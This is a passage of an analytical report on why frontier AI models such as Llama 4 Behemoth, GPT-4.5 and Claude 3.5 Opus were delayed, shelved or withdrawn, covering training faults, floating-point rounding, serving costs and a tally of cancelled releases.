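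Dwarkesh Patel mentions the same explanation in his notes, but calls it a rumour. He wrote the notes ten months after the SemiAnalysis article, following a conversation with someone he does not name, so the rumour may have started with that article. Meta's announcement says that in Maverick each token goes to a shared expert and one other, which sounds like token-choice routing. The announcement does not describe how Meta routed tokens in Behemoth.

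Token-choice routing can also leak information if developers limit how many tokens an expert accepts. In the second case in the table, tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 all score highest for A. If A can take only three, it does not process token 2, which has the lowest score of the four. Token 6 has again changed what happens to token 2. Dwarkesh Patel wrote that this was "apparently" a problem with Gemini 2 Pro, but that claim is also hearsay.

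### A new data source in the middle of the run

Meta had been training on public collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. According to Patel and colleagues, it switched during the Behemoth run to pages from its own web crawler. They considered the new source generally better, but Meta had not tested its cleaning process at that scale and struggled to remove duplicates and poor text. Duplicates waste compute on text the model has already learned from and encourage it to memorise.

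A mid-run change also makes other problems harder to find. Some text is easier to predict, so a change in the data can raise or lower the training error even if the model is no better or worse. If Meta also changed the routing method during the run, as SemiAnalysis claims, its engineers would have struggled to separate the effects. A fixed set of test text helps only if none of it appears in the training data. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI discovered such an overlap while training GPT-4.5.

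The firm also noted that Meta, unlike other leading developers, did not use YouTube data, and suggested that this made it harder to build a model for text and images. The missing data may have limited the model's quality, but Meta would have known about it from the start.

### Untested choices

The fourth cause SemiAnalysis gives is inadequate testing before the run. Developers normally test each design change by training two small models that differ only in that change, a comparison known as an ablation. They then repeat the test at increasing sizes to check that the benefit holds. SemiAnalysis wrote that Meta had competing research directions and no leader who chose between them, and that some design choices went into Behemoth without proper ablations.

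Small untested changes can cancel out tested ones. Suppose two changes each make training 1.2 times as efficient, and Meta adds a third that it believes is equally good. It would expect training to be about 1.7 times as efficient (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2). If the third change actually multiplies efficiency by 0.7, the combined result is only 1.01 times the original. The person Dwarkesh Patel spoke to also stressed that such improvements must be combined in a disciplined way, because each can introduce a subtle bug.

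Meta evidently did some careful scaling work, however. In its April announcement, the company said that a new technique, MetaP, let it reliably set important training parameters, and that the settings worked across different model sizes and amounts of data. MetaP covers settings such as learning rates, so it doesn't rule out the architectural mistakes that SemiAnalysis describes.

### Rounding errors and other hidden bugs

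An arithmetic error can also make a run go wrong, even if the design and data are sound. Developers spread training across thousands of chips. Each chip uses its share of the text to calculate how much to adjust each parameter, and the chips then add their results. Dwarkesh Patel wrote that OpenAI "apparently" did this addition in 16-bit floating point when it first trained GPT-4, which slowed the training and initially damaged it.

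A 16-bit floating-point number has ten binary digits for its fraction, which gives 1,024 equal steps between one power of two and the next. So the steps get wider as the numbers get larger.

| Range | Gap between neighbouring numbers | Effect of adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | about 0.001 | exact |
| 512 to 1,024 | 0.5 | exact |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1 | exact |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2 | lost at 2,048 |

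If a computer starts at zero and adds 1 ten thousand times in the 16-bit format FP16, the total is correct up to 2,048. FP16 can't represent the next total, 2,049, which lies exactly halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The standard rule for ties chooses the number whose last stored binary digit is zero, which is 2,048. Every later addition rounds back the same way, so the final total is 2,048 instead of 10,000.

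Dwarkesh Patel writes in his notes that the total gets stuck at 1,024 and ends up wrong by a factor of ten. This is incorrect, because the format can represent 1,025 exactly. He puts the gap between representable numbers from 1 to 2 at about 0.001, which implies a gap of 1 from 1,024 to 2,048. The mechanism he describes is still real.

How much precision a real training run loses when chips add their results together depends on the order of the additions. Adding in pairs loses little because the partial totals stay similar in size. If each chip adds its result to a running total, small contributions disappear once the total is large. With 32-bit numbers, a running total of ones doesn't stop growing until about 16.8 million, but the chips have to exchange twice as much data as with 16-bit numbers.

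Such errors are dangerous because they are biased. Suppose each of 100 steps introduces an error of 0.01. If the errors are random in direction, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, but if they all go the same way, the total is 1. The training run doesn't crash in either case, so engineers may notice only that the model is worse than predicted.

If the GPT-4 bug was real, OpenAI fixed it or restarted the run, because the model's final error closely matched the company's prediction. A serious bug can therefore delay a model without ending it. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether companies might eventually learn all the ways a run can fail. The person he asked expected new problems to keep appearing as runs grow, and said numerical errors alone can take many forms.

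One of those forms affects reinforcement learning. The model generates answers with one software system and learns from them with another. If the two round numbers differently, the model learns from answers that its current version would have produced with a slightly different probability. Meta had rebuilt its reinforcement-learning system for Behemoth so that these tasks could run separately on different chips. This kind of error could therefore have occurred, but nobody has reported that it did.

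### Technical failure, reorganisation or a smaller substitute?

The newspaper reports are the best evidence that Behemoth had technical problems. The *Journal* and the *Times* both reported disappointing performance, two months apart, and the *Journal* described engineers trying and failing to improve the model. Both papers' sources were anonymous, but some details were unflattering to Meta, which declined to deny them to the *Journal*.

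Meta's benchmark claims in April point the other way, but outsiders can't check them, and Meta's handling of other Llama 4 results gives reason for caution. Dow Jones reported that Meta had submitted a customised version of Maverick, not the one it released, to a popular chatbot leaderboard. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The excerpted remark is about Llama 4 generally and does not single out Behemoth.

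The four causes that SemiAnalysis proposed are less certain than the fact that Behemoth disappointed. The firm cited sources inside Meta's infrastructure organisation for the name of a data center project, but introduced its list of causes with "we believe" and gave no source for it. The mechanisms are real and would reduce a model's quality, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because Meta has published neither the training curve nor any ablations.

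Behemoth also worked well enough to be a useful teacher for Maverick. Maverick used about a sixteenth as much training compute as Llama 3's largest model, calculated with the same formula, but scored 69.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against the older model's 49.0. The survey *The Llama 4 Herd* collects these scores, which Meta reported itself. Newer data and better post-training probably explain part of the gain, but Maverick is unlikely to have scored this well if its teacher had been completely broken.

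The disappointing results seem to have led to Meta's reorganisation, which then stopped the work on Behemoth. The reorganisation can't explain the delays in April and May, which happened before Meta announced the new lab. The *Journal* had reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress and were considering management changes. LeCun told the *Financial Times* that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

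The new leaders may still have ended a project that their predecessors would have finished. They had no stake in Behemoth, and they were considering a closed model. Serving cost, the likely reason for Anthropic's decision on 3.5 Opus, explains less here because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and could have released Behemoth without paying to run it for anyone. Other companies could have hosted it or distilled it. Meta would mainly have risked its reputation, because users could have tested the claims it made in April.

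Soon after the preview, a commenter on an online forum suggested a third explanation, that Meta had already given up on the true flagship. The commenter argued that Meta had announced a training run on more than 100,000 chips and could have used over 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times Behemoth's compute. On this view, Behemoth was a smaller project, and the large run had in effect moved to Llama 5.

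The only evidence that Meta gave a mid-sized model the name of a failed larger one is the gap between the hardware Meta had and the 32,000 chips it used. That gap is puzzling, but Meta may have needed its other chips for products and experiments, or may not have been able to train across all of them. The commenter's own calculation also suggests that Meta designed Behemoth to be this size. Llama 3's largest model used about 37 tokens per parameter, and a mixture-of-experts model of Behemoth's shape needs roughly three times as many per active parameter. That gives about 35 trillion tokens, close to the number Meta reported. The match would probably be worse if Meta had renamed a mid-sized model.

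Meta most likely planned a model of this size, trained it with some of the faults that SemiAnalysis describes, and got a modest improvement that post-training could not increase. The new leadership would then have had little reason to continue. It is much less certain that the faults were decisive, since a run without them might also have disappointed with the same amount of compute.

### What Meta has said since

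Asked about Llama 4 in a July 2025 interview with The Information, Zuckerberg said that the rest of the field was "accelerating" and "moving faster", according to Siegler's *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*. He also described the new lab as a "clean slate", mainly as an attraction for recruits. In January 2026 Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything", according to Finviz's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth calls Llama 4 a disappointment* (2026).

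Bosworth gave a fuller account in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2026). He said Meta had put all its promising research into Llama 3 and had "unwittingly killed the pipeline" of longer-term work. By the time it built Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning and mixture-of-experts models. Executives often blame past failures on a problem they have since fixed, and Bosworth was promoting Meta's newer models. Meta designed those models to catch up after Llama 4 fell behind, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But his account agrees with SemiAnalysis on where Meta was weak, and a company new to mixture-of-experts training would be more likely to choose a poor routing method.

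None of these remarks mentions Behemoth by name. In the same interview, though, Bosworth said that a company now wants a "very expensive, exquisitely intelligent model" to distil into cheaper ones and use directly only when necessary. Zuckerberg had suggested a similar use for Behemoth in April 2025.

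## When does a finished model cost too much to sell, and was GPT-4.5 such a case?

Meta never found out what customers would pay for Behemoth, but OpenAI did sell developers access to a very large model, GPT-4.5, through its API for 137 days in 2025. The prices and scores of GPT-4.5 and the cheaper model that replaced it are public, and OpenAI gave some reasons for the withdrawal. Outsiders can use this evidence to examine whether GPT-4.5 was a bad model or cost too much to run for what it could do.

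### From Orion to GPT-4.5

In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch its next large model, code-named Orion, by December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the report as "fake news", according to Digital Money Box's *OpenAI’s Orion*, and a spokesperson said the company had no plans to release a model with that code name that year. The denial was literally true, since OpenAI released Orion in February 2025, as GPT-4.5.

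In November The Information, a technology news site, reported that Orion had disappointed OpenAI's staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck* described its improvement over GPT-4 as "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3. The article also mentioned weak gains in coding, poor training data and possibly higher costs. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training. OpenAI had trained it partly on text from GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, and one employee saw a risk that it would resemble them in some respects, according to The Decoder.

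Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of scaling, saw the lesser name, GPT-4.5, as an admission of failure. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, written before the release, he argued that Orion had failed and that OpenAI wanted to ship it because it could not improve it further.

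GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time. OpenAI reported that it correctly answered 62.5 per cent of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, against 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on the type of question. But it solved only 36.7 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition, while the small reasoning model o3-mini solved 87.3 per cent. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that it scored 45 per cent on a code-editing test, behind DeepSeek V3 at 48 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60.

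OpenAI was also short of chips on launch day. Altman wrote that the company had wanted to immediately offer the "giant" and "expensive" model to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan but was "out of GPUs", Quartz reported. Plus subscribers had to wait until the following week.

### What OpenAI said about the withdrawal

OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's API shutdown in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the post that launched GPT-4.1. It said the new model offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency". It called GPT-4.5 an experiment it had learned a lot from, and promised to carry the creativity and writing quality that developers liked into later models.

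The scores in that post only partly support the comparison. OpenAI published results for both models on 14 academic, coding and instruction-following tests. GPT-4.5 was ahead on nine, GPT-4.1 on four, and they tied on one. Most of GPT-4.5's leads were small, such as 69.5 per cent against 66.3 on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 had a large lead on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, scoring 54.6 per cent against 38.0. The text of the post puts this lead at 26.6 points, but the scores in its table give 16.6. GPT-4.1 could also read about eight times as much text at once, and its training data ran to June 2024, while GPT-4.5's ended in October 2023.

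In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), several developers wrote that GPT-4.5 understood complicated requests better than any other model, and some asked OpenAI to raise the price instead of removing the model from the API. The thread is weak evidence of overall demand, because its posters were probably the model's keenest users. When a reminder email revived the complaints in June, OpenAI told VentureBeat (2025) that it had no plans to remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT.

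Paying ChatGPT users could still use GPT-4.5 for another eleven months. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI gave them 30 days' notice in its *Model Release Notes*, where it described GPT-4.5 and o3 as older models "with limited usage". The notice set the removal for 27 June, but OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives the date as 26 June. By then GPT-4.5 was the last GPT-4 family model that ChatGPT users could choose, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June*. OpenAI had removed GPT-4.1, the recommended replacement in the API, from ChatGPT four months earlier.

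OpenAI only partly explained why it withdrew GPT-4.5. It mentioned cost, speed, low usage and the need to support future models, but it did not publish how many chips the model occupied, how many people used it, or whether OpenAI lost money on it at the price it charged.

### How unusual was a life of 137 days?

Many model versions have their release dates in their names, so readers can use OpenAI's list of deprecations to compare how long the company kept them in the API. The October and December 2026 shutdowns below are scheduled.

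| Model version | Released | API shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 137 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 319 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 604 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 675 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 893 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 |

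The closest comparison is with o1-preview, the only other preview in the table. It lasted more than twice as long as GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had released a finished o1 well before shutting the preview down. GPT-4.5 never got past the preview stage. Still, OpenAI gave developers 91 days' notice, while its current rules allow as little as two weeks for a preview.

### What a chip has to earn

A model with more active parameters uses more chip time per token. The company has to recover the cost of that time, and if it is short of chips, it also has to consider what it could earn by using them for something else.

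Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and can generate a million tokens an hour with a small model, while a large model needs 15 times as much chip time per token. These figures are invented, but the prices in the last row match what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 output.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per chip-hour | 1,000,000 | 66,667 |
| Price per million tokens that covers the chip | $2 | $30 |
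| Price per million tokens that earns $10 per chip-hour | $10 | $150 |

At $75 per million tokens, the large model would bring in $5 an hour from a chip that costs $2 an hour. That is a good business if the company has spare chips. If it is turning away customers for the small model, it gives up $5 in revenue for every hour a chip runs the large one instead. To earn the same per chip, it has to charge 15 times as much per token for the large model as for the small one.

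OpenAI's actual prices come from its page *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) and the GPT-4.1 announcement.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | GPT-4.5's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75.00 | $150 | |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 | 30 (input), 15 (output) |
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00 | $8 | 37.5 (input), 18.75 (output) |

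A request with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would have cost 30 cents with GPT-4.5, 1.25 cents with GPT-4o and 1 cent with GPT-4.1. These prices do not show how much larger GPT-4.5 was, because OpenAI may have taken different profit margins on the three models or set a high price for GPT-4.5 to limit demand. A model with few users also costs more to run per token, because processing many requests together saves money.

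OpenAI had charged nearly as much before. Its deprecation list gives $60 and $120 for the version of GPT-4 that could read longer texts, so GPT-4.5 cost only a quarter more. OpenAI kept that older model in the API for more than two years. When it launched the older model in 2023, it had no cheaper model that was nearly as good, whereas GPT-4.5 was on sale alongside GPT-4o from the first day and GPT-4.1 within seven weeks.

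OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or customers' requests, according to Epoch AI. Any chip it set aside for GPT-4.5 was unavailable to its researchers, which fits the company's remark at launch about balancing current models against future ones.

One of the users who offered to pay more suggested that OpenAI could keep a couple of machines on standby at almost no cost. A few machines would indeed be a trivial expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but the API allowed its largest customers up to two million tokens a minute. One such customer using the whole allowance for output would occupy 1,800 chips at the invented rate of 66,667 tokens per chip-hour. Real requests consist largely of input, which takes less computing to process, but OpenAI would still have had to plan for sudden surges. In ChatGPT it could limit how many messages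 each subscriber sent, which may be why it kept GPT-4.5 there for so much longer.

### Why keep a model that is too expensive to sell?

A company can use a large model as a teacher at a small fraction of the cost of selling it. With the invented figures above, writing 10 billion tokens of training examples for a smaller model would cost $300,000 and take 150,000 chip-hours, or about 200 chips running for a month. Serving customers a trillion tokens a month would take about 20,000 chips running continuously.

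Anthropic may have used Claude 3.5 Opus as a teacher for other models, as Meta did with Behemoth. OpenAI has not said whether it used GPT-4.5 to teach any later model. It promised to pass on the model's writing quality, which it could have done through distillation or through ordinary post-training on human feedback. At the launch, OpenAI described only the reverse process, training a larger model on data derived from smaller ones.

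Companies can also spend more on training to spend less on serving. Patel and colleagues noted in their 2024 article on scaling laws that developers sometimes train a model on more data than is efficient for its size, and named GPT-4o and Llama as examples. Suppose two models are equally good. The larger one costs $100 million to train and $10 per million tokens to run, while the smaller one costs $200 million to train and $2 per million tokens to run. The smaller model saves $8 per million tokens and recovers its extra training cost after 12.5 trillion tokens. The more customers a company expects, the stronger its reason to choose the smaller model.

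### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, OpenAI's next major release after GPT-4.5, broke the company's pattern of using more training compute for each major release. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably did this because post-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model.

Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024 they found new reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning models, and Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget costs an extra $4 million, while tripling a $200 million pretraining budget costs an extra $400 million. Epoch AI's main comparison is between two ways of reaching the same performance:

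| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Smaller model with the new methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI acknowledges that the tenfold saving in pretraining is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark. Its notes put GPT-4.5's training cost only slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, so the $200 million estimate may be too low. The table also covers only final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was likely to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

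OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the specialised data. A larger model takes longer to run through each practice task, so every experiment costs more. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI inferred these reasons from outside the company. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The Anthropic model had scored 11 points higher than GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

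Epoch AI was less sure that serving cost affected the choice. If OpenAI had worried mainly about the cost of running a large model, it could have trained one and distilled it into a smaller one. But that takes longer than starting with a small model, and Epoch AI itself said OpenAI was in a hurry.

The advantage of post-training was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million budget would reach $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling GPT-4.5's pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

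### Uneconomic or failed?

A failed model performs worse than its developer's scaling law predicts, while an uneconomic one performs as predicted but costs more than customers will pay. The reports about Orion do not clearly distinguish between the two.

The main complaint was that Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, while OpenAI was aiming for only a tenfold increase with GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a talk in which Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, called it "another 10x jump". With the exponent of 0.154 from the first section, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the model's error by 0.508 in that section's units, and a further tenfold increase reduces it by 0.147. Because the second improvement is less than a third of the first, the complaint is consistent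 with a successful run as well as a failed one.

Benchmark scores give some evidence that the run succeeded. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow fitted a trend relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores across eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend predicts, or better. This evidence is not decisive, because OpenAI had two years after GPT-4 to improve its data and methods, and those improvements may have hidden smaller-than-expected gains from scale. The trend also comes from another company's models, and the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute comes from outside OpenAI.

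OpenAI's own prediction would be a better standard, but the company never published one for GPT-4.5 as it had for GPT-4. Such a prediction can also be unreliable if the training data includes some of the test text (known as contamination). To avoid this, OpenAI measured GPT-4.5's progress mainly on private data that it kept out of training, such as its own code repository, according to Weights & Biases.

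Even slight contamination can distort a scaling law. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test. Even a single copy let the models reach an error below the floor for clean training data.

Contamination in the small test runs that a developer uses to fit its curve can make the curve too optimistic. Suppose the true errors are 2.000 at one unit of compute and 1.492 at 100, but the larger test model has memorised some of the test and appears to reach 1.450. A curve with a floor of 1 fitted through 2.000 and 1.450 predicts an error of 1.302 at 1,000 units, when the true error would be 1.345. Tested on clean data, the final model would appear to fall short by 0.043, nearly a third of the real gain from the last tenfold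 increase in compute, even though its training went as it should have. Contamination may also hide a real shortfall if the developer tests the final model on the same text. Nothing public shows whether contamination affected the curve that OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 was probably a sound model that cost too much to sell. It was better than GPT-4o and roughly on trend, and OpenAI's stated reasons for withdrawing it match the prices. But it fell short of OpenAI's ambitions, since the company had apparently meant it to be GPT-5 and a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding. Internal records of the predicted and actual error on clean data could change this conclusion, and figures for revenue per chip would show whether cost was the real reason for the withdrawal.

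### When cheaper chips change the answer

Cheaper chips can make a large model worth buying even if its price relative to small models stays the same. In the example above, a request cost 28.75 cents more with GPT-4.5 than with GPT-4o. A customer willing to pay an extra 10 cents for the better answer would not buy it. If chip costs and both models' prices fall to a third, the difference is about 9.6 cents and the same customer would buy it, although GPT-4.5 still costs 24 times as much as GPT-4o.

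This works only if the company passes the savings on. While chips are scarce, the company can fill its chips with requests for the small model, so it will still want the large one to earn as much per hour of chip time. New chips may also help some models more than others. A very large model, for example, has to be spread over many chips, so it gains more from chips with more memory.

Small models also improve while a company waits for cheaper chips. GPT-4.1 cost a fifth less per token than GPT-4o and beat GPT-4.5 at fixing software, so customers had less to gain from GPT-4.5 just as OpenAI was deciding whether to keep it. By the time chips are cheap enough to run the old model, its training data is out of date. A company that wants a large model again is therefore more likely to train a new one than to bring the old one back.

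## How many other frontier models slipped or vanished?

GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Opus and Llama 4 Behemoth are the best-documented cases, but companies have delayed and dropped other models since at least 2023. The table lists those three and six others. The slip is the time between the release date a company gave, or the press reported, and the actual release.

| Model | First public sign | Planned date | Outcome | Slip | Stated reason | Evidence |
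|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2024, from a leaker | Never released | | None | Anonymous sources |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | | Removed from ChatGPT and restored, August 2025; retired there February 2026 | | Low use, better successors | Company |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | June 2024 | By end of 2024 | Never released | | None | Company for the promise, anonymous sources for the training |
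| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | October 2024, as Orion | By December 2024 | Released February 2025, removed from API July 2025 | About two months | Cost and speed, for the removal | Press for the plan, company for the rest |
| o3 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Early 2025 | Cancelled as a separate model, then released April 2025 | Two to three months | Changed plans for GPT-5 | Company |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | March 2025 | Mid-July 2025, after an earlier delay | Released August 2025 | About three weeks | Safety tests | Company |
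| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | April, then June, then autumn 2025 | Never released | | None | Company for the preview, anonymous sources for the delays |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google) | By July 2026 | | Shelved by October 2026 | | None known | Press |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | October 2026 | Shelved | | Safety tests, as reported | Press |

### Models that never came out

The Information reported in October 2023 that OpenAI began work on Arrakis in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI wanted a model that would make the chatbot cheaper to run. It also wanted to show Microsoft, with which it was finishing negotiations over a $10 billion deal, how quickly it could produce successive large models. By the middle of 2023 OpenAI had dropped the launch because the model ran less efficiently than expected, according to people with knowledge of the situation.

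OpenAI made GPT-4.5 much larger to get a better model, which made it expensive to run. Arrakis had almost the opposite problem. OpenAI designed it to save money, but the savings fell short. So a cancelled model isn't necessarily evidence about whether larger models keep improving, and Arrakis provides little.

Other details about Arrakis come from a leaker called FeltSteam, whose claims The Decoder collected. FeltSteam described a model that could produce images and video as well as text, made fewer factual errors than GPT-4, learned partly from synthetic data and would come out in 2024. But FeltSteam also suggested that Arrakis was less a single model than a system for making more efficient ones, and that it might have helped with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a system for making other models would be unlikely to need its own release date. The table includes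 the 2024 date only because there is no better one.

*OpenAI's winning streak falters with reported failure of 'Arrakis' project* (Meyer, 2023) treated the reported failure as a break in what had looked like nonstop success. OpenAI had never announced Arrakis, and the report appeared some months after the company abandoned it. Without the leak, outsiders would still have seen an unbroken run of releases.

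There is less evidence about Gemini 3.5 Pro. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis judged it "not even Opus level on coding" in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), which rated Meta's prospects above Google's but gave no scores for the model. United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved it. If both are right, Google may have decided that the model was too far behind its rivals to be worth selling, but neither source establishes that this was the reason.

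### Models that came late or came back

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 and not release it separately. He reversed the decision about seven weeks later, in early April, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. This table would have listed o3 as shelved if it had been compiled in March 2025.

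OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice. On 12 July 2025 Altman wrote that the company had planned to launch it the following week but needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He didn't know how long that would take. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, which quotes the post, notes that OpenAI had already delayed the model once that summer. OpenAI released it as gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July launch.

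GPT-4o's case was different because it was already a popular product. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then brought it back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had said they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company used that feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

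The 0.1 per cent figure for GPT-4o is more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.5, whose usage it described only as "limited". The company did not say whether the figure was a share of all ChatGPT users or only of those whose plans let them choose GPT-4o. If it was a share of all users, the share among those who could choose the model was higher. The announcement also left GPT-4o in the API, so only some users lost access.

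### Counting the outcomes

| Outcome | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Never released | 5 | Arrakis, Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth, Gemini 3.5 Pro, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Released late | 3 | GPT-4.5, o3, OpenAI's open-weight model |
| Released under another name | 1 | GPT-4.5 |
| Withdrawn | 2 | GPT-4.5, GPT-4o |

The numbers add up to eleven for nine models because GPT-4.5 counts three times, as late, renamed and withdrawn.

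All three late models came out within about three months of the planned date. When a gap lasted longer, the company eventually released a different model instead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eleven months after promising Claude 3.5 Opus. Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI organisation, in April 2026, a year after previewing Behemoth. Kan and colleagues found that Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open Chinese models of about the same date, on most benchmarks, so it did not put Meta back at the frontier.

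Companies were also more willing to explain themselves when customers already had the model or soon would. OpenAI gave at least a partial reason for all four models in the table that reached users. Of the five that never did, only GPT-6.1 Astra has a reported reason other than anonymous sources' claims about performance or cost. A company that withdraws a product has to answer to the people who were using it, a pressure it doesn't face with an unreleased model.

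### How the choice of cases affects the counts

The table includes only models that something went wrong with, so five unreleased out of nine is not the rate at which companies fail to release the models they announce. Estimating that rate would require a count of all the frontier models that companies announced or that the press reported as planned, including those that arrived on time. Five unreleased models would be 20 per cent of the total if there were 25 such models over the period, and 5 per cent if there were 100.

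The table also overrepresents companies that talk about their plans. OpenAI accounts for six of the nine cases, but its executives announce models early and reporters cover it closely, so its changes of plan are easier to notice. A company that says nothing until launch day can abandon training runs without publicly missing a date. The table also omits models such as DeepSeek R2 and Meta's Avocado, which were widely discussed as expected releases, because they lack a firm source for both the plan and the outcome.

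Cases can also change category. Claude 3.5 Opus looked delayed until Opus 4 replaced it, and o3 looked cancelled until OpenAI released it. The two shelved models from 2026 are recent enough that Google or OpenAI could still release either one, perhaps under a new name. The count of five is therefore more likely to fall than the count of three late releases, though new leaks about old projects would add to the five.

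### How much compute leads to no released model?

Leaks reveal individual projects, but spending figures give a rough idea of how much work outsiders never see. As noted in the first section, Denain and Wu estimated that only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The way Epoch AI made the estimate shows why the remainder, about $4.5 billion, should not be read as money spent on failures.

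The $5 billion total is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figure for the last quarter of 2024 is a projection. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, a period chosen to allow for the delay between training and release. It left out smaller preparatory runs.

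GPT-4.5 was by far the largest of those models. With the middle (geometric mean) of each of Epoch AI's ranges, its cost was:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That is about four-fifths of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI estimates for final runs. If OpenAI had shelved GPT-4.5 as Anthropic shelved Claude 3.5 Opus, the visible share of its research and development compute would have been about 2 per cent. It would have been nearly 6 per cent using the lower figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5 from Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-5, and other assumptions change the result less.

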